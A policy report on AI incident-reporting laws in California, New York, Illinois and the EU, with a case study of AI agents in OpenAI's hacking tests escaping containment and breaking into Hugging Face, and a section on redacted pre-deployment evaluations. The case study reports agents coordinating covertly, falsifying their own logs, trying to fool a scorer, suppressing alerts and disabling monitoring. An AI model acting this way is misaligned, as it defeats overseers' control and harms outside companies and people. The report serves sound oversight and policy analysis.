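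### California: four items in fifteen days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It applies to developers that have trained a model, or begun to, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
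- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The Act reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

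Most near misses and much real damage fall outside this list. California officials said that even the July break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI.

The report is short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could comply by filing half a page, even if its engineers had written eleven pages about the incident. The company must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

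Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). That office or the Attorney General may share them with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. CalMatters (2025), a news site, reports that even legislators may receive copies with the trade secrets blacked out.

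SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, so members of the public can't demand them. The exemption also covers whistleblowers' reports and summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, which an archive would also want. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state these summaries every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

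From January 2027, Cal OES must also give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may publish very little to avoid identifying one.

In some ways this exemption gives a company less protection than the British bar gives a householder. Officials may refuse to hand over a report, but SB 53 creates no offence for an official who leaks one. The US census law keeps census answers out of court, but SB 53 doesn't do the same for reports, so a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to make its plain statement very short.

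### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), require the same four items but allow only 72 hours. That period starts when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, whichever comes first. The exemption from the state's freedom of information law also covers any copy that officials send to another government body. SB 53 has no such wording. Neither state can control what happens to a copy in a federal agency's files, because federal law governs it.

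The Illinois General Assembly passed the third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in 2026. It also sets a 72-hour deadline, and developers must report to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the law.

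The Illinois law also requires each large developer, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the Act's transparency rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement. An early draft of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate's website, did include one.

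Auditors may see unredacted material, but the developer may stop them from taking notes or removing copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. The state gets the redacted version too. The Act lets the developer redact the report even when officials ask to see it. The developer may therefore hold the only complete copy, and nobody else ever gains a right to read the redacted parts.

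| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Exempt from public records law | Yes | Yes, including copies sent to other state bodies | Yes, including full audit reports and auditors' papers |
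| End date of the exemption | None | None | None |
| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| What the developer must keep | Text it redacts from published documents, for five years | The same | The same, plus full audit reports while a model is deployed and for five years after |

The Illinois exemption is also meant to protect whistleblowers, but it refers to employee reports made under Section 30 of the Act. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 provides no way to report anything. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might well apply the exemption anyway, but an employee who accuses a frontier developer of endangering the public can't be sure that it covers the report.

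State files may also have gaps. All three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead, once the state has designated one. In New York, such a developer must still send the state a copy of each report. California and Illinois don't require this, so they could have no report of an incident that was reported only to the federal government.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models. These providers must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, sets out the detailed terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the terms for incidents as a first report within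 2 to 15 days, a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and retention of the documents for at least five years.

Under Article 78 of the Act, the authorities and anyone else who helps to apply it must keep the information they obtain confidential to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security, among other things. Because Article 78 binds the people who hold the information, it is closer to a statutory bar than the American exemptions are, though it sets no criminal penalty. The duty has no end date. The EU's general law on access to documents limits most grounds for refusal to 30 years, but it allows refusals based on commercial interests to last longer, and an AI company would presumably rely on that exception.

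Article 78 also requires the authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. This duty is subject to other EU and national law, so archive rules might save some of the files. But the default is nearly the opposite of the British rule for census returns, which officials must keep safe for a century for future readers.

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties would cover far more suppliers than the few companies that train frontier models. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

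### Voluntary guidance from Washington

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In October 2026 the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which recommends ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. One is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

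The agencies define a "control incident" much more broadly than the states define a critical safety incident. It happens when an agent compromises its operator's limits or safeguards by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. This counts even if nobody is hurt and the agent never leaves the company's own computers. A near miss is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page.

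A company that followed this advice would keep and report far more than state law requires, and there may be a lot to report. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped their test environments over the summer. That is a guess, and the wide range suggests that nobody has kept a proper count.

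Advice on keeping evidence is also at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI.

The White House has a separate process that outsiders know little about. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* explains that an executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Classified benchmarks determine which models the framework covers. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the framework gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The White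 House planned to keep the framework private, and the companies it had consulted were essentially relying on their memory of it. An archive would need a copy of the framework as well as any reports that companies make under it, because historians couldn't otherwise judge whether the companies had complied.

### Secrecy without an end, records without a future

None of the state exemptions expires, although legislatures can set end dates for exemptions. Illinois added its AI exemption to a long list in the state's freedom of information law, where another exemption, covering expressway cameras and police number-plate readers, ends on 1 July 2028. A general archive law might still open an old report if the state had kept it, but the AI laws don't require the state to keep reports for any set period.

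Companies are required to keep even less. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026), like California's law, requires a developer that redacts a document it publishes under the Act to keep the redacted text for five years. The rule doesn't cover an agent's logs, messages between engineers or an internal account of what went wrong, because the developer never had to publish those. Illinois audit reports are kept longer, but they concern compliance in general and needn't describe any single incident in detail.

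The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind each assessment of a model. They had to keep that information for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. The New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment shows that the legislature repealed that article and replaced it with one that has no such rule.

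Suppose a frontier developer has a serious incident in February 2027. If it has signed the EU's code and the incident counts as serious under that code, it can delete its documents from early 2032. An archive with a 20-year closure period would open in 2047, when the documents could have been gone for 15 years. If only American state law applied, the developer could delete its logs almost at once, unless it expected a lawsuit. US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep for a case, but that duty ends with the case, and a near miss with no victim may never lead to one.

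An opening date for the reports alone would still let historians see which companies reported, when, and how their descriptions of the event to officials differed from what they were telling customers. But a half-page statement won't show why an agent acted as it did or how long staff had known about the fault.

The census avoids this problem because the householder's form is the record, and the state holds it. With AI incidents, the state receives an extract and the company keeps the original. A law that opened the reports after a fixed time would also have to make companies deposit the originals, or at least keep them until then. Keeping them depends on the company surviving, and it leaves the evidence with the party that has the most reason to regret it.

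Keeping logs longer would prolong the privacy and legal risks of holding them, and a company might respond by logging less. A retention rule that didn't also specify what to log could therefore produce an archive that covers more years in less detail.

### The case for keeping the reports secret

California's constitution requires legislators to give a reason whenever a law limits public access to records. For this exemption, they wrote that the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Both are good reasons to keep a report secret this year, but neither obviously justifies keeping it secret permanently. The response to an incident usually ends within months, and a weakness in a company's defences stops being dangerous once everyone affected has fixed it. Instructions for making a pathogen are an exception, but a developer can easily leave those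 out of a short and plain statement.

The stated reason doesn't mention trade secrets, though other parts of SB 53 protect them. The case for an open-ended exemption is somewhat better for trade secrets, because a rival could still use a good training method after the model trained with it was obsolete, and nobody can say in advance for how long. But most incident reports wouldn't need to describe such a method.

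Industry's main argument, made in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), is that companies will be less willing to share near misses voluntarily if the law requires reports on too many kinds of event. Companies do share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous new abilities, but found it unclear how they use the agreement.

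Confidentiality may encourage candour even where reporting is compulsory. The company makes the first judgement about whether an incident qualifies, and in a doubtful case it may be more inclined to report if it knows the public won't read the report. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Nobody has had time to measure whether confidentiality affects reporting, since the oldest of the three laws has been in force for less than a year.

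Secrecy also keeps the reports from people who could use them for purposes other than assigning blame. Wei and Heim list several, including checking whether safety measures work and helping insurers estimate risks. An insurer setting a premium for a company that deploys AI agents would learn a lot from ten years of incident reports, even fairly old ones. Under the state laws, it gets only an annual summary, and only if officials agree to release it.

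### What GovAI and Carnegie would change

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI starts from the fact that the public learned of the summer's incidents from sources other than mandatory reports: independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and AI developers' own announcements.

Two of its seven recommendations would directly help an archive. One is for legislators to specify which data developers must preserve, which would address the retention gap. The other is for them to test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. A third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU doesn't require either. An investigator's file would give an archive an account of the event from someone other than the supplier.

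GovAI would also have companies report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The early draft of New York's bill contained roughly similar language. It defined a safety incident to include a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if no one was hurt, provided that the event was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

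The remaining proposals would make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent. They would also require developers to plan repairs, prove they had made them, and share what they learned with other developers. This tracing would matter even more to a historian than to a regulator, because a regulator can still question the engineers.

Safe harbours are the hardest of these to design, for the same reason as a penalty waiver under SAFE. Kolt and colleagues support them too, but also suggest a kind of deposit that developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages as they took part in good faith. That would reward reporting without taking anything from victims. Someone would still have to judge good faith, which is difficult when the main question is what a company has left out.

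*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit themselves to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check it. The report argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, strengthen independent evaluation, and decide how officials should sort the reports they get. One of its authors has since joined Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

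Officials can do their checks without any public release, so the Carnegie approach could achieve its aims even if every report stayed closed. But the public would have to trust that officials had checked properly. An opening date would let outsiders later test whether they had, and might make officials more careful in the meantime.

GovAI's seven recommendations don't include an opening date either. A legislature that wanted one would do better to set it soon. British governments refused to open the 1921 census returns early, saying they had promised householders not to. AI companies could raise a similar objection if they had filed reports for twenty years under an exemption with no end date.

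## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: who learned what, and when

No AI law required anyone to tell the public about the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it hasn't caused concrete harm. The two companies involved published information about it anyway, and by the end of August outsiders could read more than 120 pages about the event. The case therefore gives a fair idea of what a long seal would have delayed and protected.

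### From a note in May to a lawsuit in November

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the models as agents in closed test environments, without the safeguards that stop its public products from attacking other systems. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face.

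OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the agents' improvised message board and going online without permission. OpenAI's technical report says a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

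On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a shared software service in its research network. It took the service offline, told the software's developer the next day and resumed the tests the day after that. The leaders of the response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

The agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed within days and announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement.

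OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained control of one of its research clusters. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials, so the companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

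On 28 July OpenAI updated its first statement, OpenAI (2026), to say that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. On 5 August, at the security conference Black Hat, its staff described the message board. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published its separate investigation with the research group Redwood Research.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that his office had issued a subpoena by 2 October. The state sued on 16 November.

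### Noticing, telling those affected, and publishing

A seal would affect only the last of the delays in this table.

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed, and when | Affected company told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages inside OpenAI | 12 May | OpenAI, late May | Not applicable | 5 August |
| Took over OpenAI's software service | 26 June | OpenAI: alert on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | Software's developer, 6 July | By 26 August |
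| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | Attack, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| Attacked OpenAI's research cluster | 13 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Not applicable | By 5 August |

OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. An earlier publication deadline would not have made it notice sooner, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

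By contrast, some OpenAI staff had seen the message board by late May, but the public didn't hear of it for about another ten weeks. The warning didn't reach the right people within the company either. If OpenAI had filed a record of the board in a sealed archive in May, the filing alone would have alerted nobody, though writing the record might have made someone look more closely.

Less is public about what OpenAI told governments. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear from this whether those authorities included the EU's AI Office and, if so, when OpenAI told it.

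### Why the state laws arguably did not apply

Arnold and Llerena wrote *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) for LawAI, a legal research group, in July, when much of the evidence was still private. They tested the break-in against the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. They quickly ruled out the three categories that require actual harm. The remaining category, deception of the developer, applies only if an incident satisfies every part of it.

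The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that this counted as deception. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public information showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

By the end of August, there was a stronger argument that the agents had acted deceptively. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. They believed, wrongly, that the program scoring the test would read those records and disqualify them for cheating. A company's lawyer could still argue that trying to fool an automatic scorer differs from deceiving the developer to escape its controls.

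Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably fell outside the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set exercises and had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest requirement to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The break-in did show that AI agents could attack a company without human direction, but Arnold and Llerena pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot", which people who think it met the requirement can cite.

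GovAI reported that California officials had concluded the break-in did not qualify. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but the law requires companies to settle difficult questions before they report. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce the information needed to answer those questions. If OpenAI's 15 days to report had started on 20 July, they would have ended on 4 August, about three weeks before METR published its evidence of deception.

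### What early publication led to

Some of what Hugging Face published was useful immediately but would be of no use to a company that first read it decades later. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and advised other companies to have one ready before an attack.

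Other developers soon disclosed similar events. In late July, KQED named only OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case of its own, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too.

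The timing makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's announcement led at least some of these companies to search their logs. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a company changing its position on regulation after the break-in, and developers could have changed their habits for the same reason. A company might also have known about its incident already and found it less embarrassing to disclose it after OpenAI had. Either way, OpenAI's publication would have brought the information out sooner. The timing could also be a coincidence, since several companies' models may have become capable of such attacks that summer, and their staff may have noticed independently.

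The evidence is clearer for OpenAI itself. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its review of the break-in was finding other cases in which models had used exposed credentials, including a few from unrelated tests. Investigating one incident can therefore uncover others, though OpenAI could have done this review without publishing anything.

A partly private exchange such as SAFE could have spread some of the same lessons. But Arnold and Llerena point out that many of the best questions about the break-in came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, discussing it in public. A private exchange would have lost most of those outside readers.

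Publication also affected the law. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. If legislators had received a confidential report instead, voters and rival companies would have had no way to judge whether the request was good.

In October Anthropic disclosed two episodes of a different kind: visa applications filed on a live government site and a false tip to Philadelphia police. A seal that kept such news from the officials concerned would be especially unsuitable, because a false application or tip can harm a real person until someone withdraws it. Telling those officials privately would be enough to correct the mistake but wouldn't warn other police forces or visa offices to expect the same thing.

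An archive alone would not have stopped any of this from being published. But it would do harm if companies or legislators treated depositing records there as a substitute for telling people now.

### The first account and the transcripts

The break-in also shows why an archive should keep more than a company's first report. On 21 July OpenAI said that "all evidence" suggested the models were intent on finding a solution to the test, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Five weeks later, METR's investigation concluded that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board. It concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

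The difference affects what a developer should repair, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has them and is trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI's first statement was labelled as preliminary and was honest, as far as anyone can tell. But a historian who found only that statement in an archive would probably misunderstand the agents' motive.

METR could correct it because OpenAI gave its investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Better tools could find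 things in the same files that nobody has noticed, which is a good reason to keep them.

The transcripts aren't a perfect record either. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An archive of AI records would therefore need logs that the agent couldn't change.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt the software service in early July, it cleared the first message board, although it preserved the service's storage, according to the technical report. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, as companies normally do after an attack. An archive would need a copy of the evidence made before repairs began.

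### What stayed private, and whom it protects

Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published investigation except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

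METR also disclosed that its investigators had worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but their unedited drafts would be among the most interesting documents in an archive because readers could compare them with the published text.

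Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Those instructions could help show how far the researchers had encouraged the agents to persist at any cost, but OpenAI didn't answer her question about them. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which included evidence from its systems.

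Some omissions protect people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI calls one service "Organization 1" because the agents had used a customer's account there to store files, and naming it could make its customers think the service was insecure. Modal, a cloud company that was named, had this problem. Fortune (2026) reported a revised account saying that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way" and that the agent had used an application a customer had left open.

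Disclosure can also harm employees. OpenAI's report doesn't name the on-call staff who advised letting the test continue on 27 June. That advice looks bad in hindsight, and anyone named would be associated with it for years. A historian might still want to know what information the staff had when they gave that advice.

Technical details are harder to assess. The companies have fixed the flaws they found, but publishing every step the agents took could teach attackers how to combine ordinary weaknesses, and that knowledge might remain useful long after the fixes.

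### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

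OpenAI's own disclosures help the state's case. Its account of the warnings in May and June supports the claim that it could have foreseen the attack. Boone writes that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

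Arnold and Llerena had predicted something like this in July, warning that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Lawyers at another developer might now advise engineers to discuss a near miss by phone or leave a doubtful decision out of the incident log, which would damage an archive more than any redaction.

So far there is little sign of this at OpenAI, which kept publishing after the state began investigating in September. But the subpoena and the lawsuit are recent, and outsiders would be slow to notice if engineers had started writing less. If OpenAI had tried to stay silent about the attack, it would probably have failed and looked much worse, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police and found OpenAI's systems in its own evidence.

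Bonta, by contrast, says that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent enough. Fifteen states have joined a coalition demanding more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI says it was for internal use only. Officials could have corrected this using the company's public reports, but not if those reports had been sealed.

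A seal on an archive's copy wouldn't have kept OpenAI's own records from California, but OpenAI may be able to withhold work prepared for its lawyers. US courts often allow this, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Some of the most detailed analysis of the break-in may therefore be unavailable even to the state. An archive would receive that analysis only if OpenAI gave up this protection or a law overrode it.

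### What only a full record could answer

Despite all that the companies published, outsiders still can't answer several basic questions:

- What exactly did OpenAI tell the agents to do, and how did it describe the limits of the test?
- What did the team that saw the message board in late May write about it, and who read their account?
- What did the on-call staff know on 27 June when they advised against stopping the test?
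- Why did so many agents stop at about the same time early on 12 July? METR looked at the transcripts and couldn't tell.
- Does OpenAI's account of May, June and the attack on its own cluster hold up? METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not try to confirm OpenAI's report.
- How many similar events did other developers find and decide not to mention?

Records at OpenAI could probably answer the first three questions. The last, which matters most for judging the industry, would need records from every frontier developer. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If companies did that, an archive would have consistent records to collect.

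For now, the lawsuit may be what keeps OpenAI's records safe. OpenAI says it has encrypted the model that drove the attack and restricted access to it. If OpenAI still has the model after the case ends, future investigators could run it again to test their explanations of what it did.

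## Pre-deployment evaluation results: what evaluators publish and what they withhold

Evaluation records, unlike incident reports, usually inform a decision about whether to release a model, so their findings are most useful before the release or soon afterwards. While GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability because the model's early test results were too strong. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Because the announcement came before release, other companies could still strengthen their defences or ask OpenAI to wait.

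A company's own staff start using a model before its release, and some models never go on sale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that outsiders who watch only product launches miss the day when a model becomes available to most employees. Any risk that the model might sabotage its developer's work starts on that day.

An evaluation can also correct what a company has told the public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed with it based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Such a correction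 is much more useful while people are still using the model.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The public version runs to 186 pages, according to a blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as low, up from very low in February.

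METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The review relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

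The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish that judgement, but readers still can't see the examples.

Someone who read only the public text in August could have learned that Anthropic's monitoring of its models' internal use had gaps and had failed at least once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on this monitoring, with a section on important limitations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a section on one case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

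A reader of the published report couldn't have known that the unpublished examples made the monitoring look worse. Mowshowitz found the report reassuring only if Anthropic had not left out the worst examples without saying so. For more than nine weeks nobody outside could tell whether it had, and since then the public has had only METR's statement that the full evidence was less favourable.

The overall rating stayed the same because METR thought the models' abilities were limited. That reason will no longer hold as models become more capable, and the rating will then depend more on the monitoring, the safeguard about which Anthropic withheld evidence.

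Another part of the report shows how redaction can remove doubt as well as facts. Brinsa writes that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but made it sound more certain than it was. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

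METR had far more access in this second review. Between 12 August and 29 October, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

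Readers can't properly check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its findings, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review METR wrote after seeing only one document, but it redacted a great deal from the assessment for which METR had seen much more material. A review may be unredacted only because the evaluator saw little or left out what it couldn't publish.

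### The UK institute publishes quickly

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It also said it would publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

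AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, concerns a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which its builders designed to be secure, with no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs. The median cost was $168.

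The institute also published facts that make the result less alarming. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders tried to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. These facts help readers judge how much the result means for a real company without helping anyone repeat the attack. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

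Even so, the institute's report appeared after OpenAI had launched the models, too late to help the public decide whether to object. Irregular, a private evaluator, published some results earlier, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, around the time of that model's release. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard hacking challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can publish scores like these on release day because the scores don't reveal the challenges.

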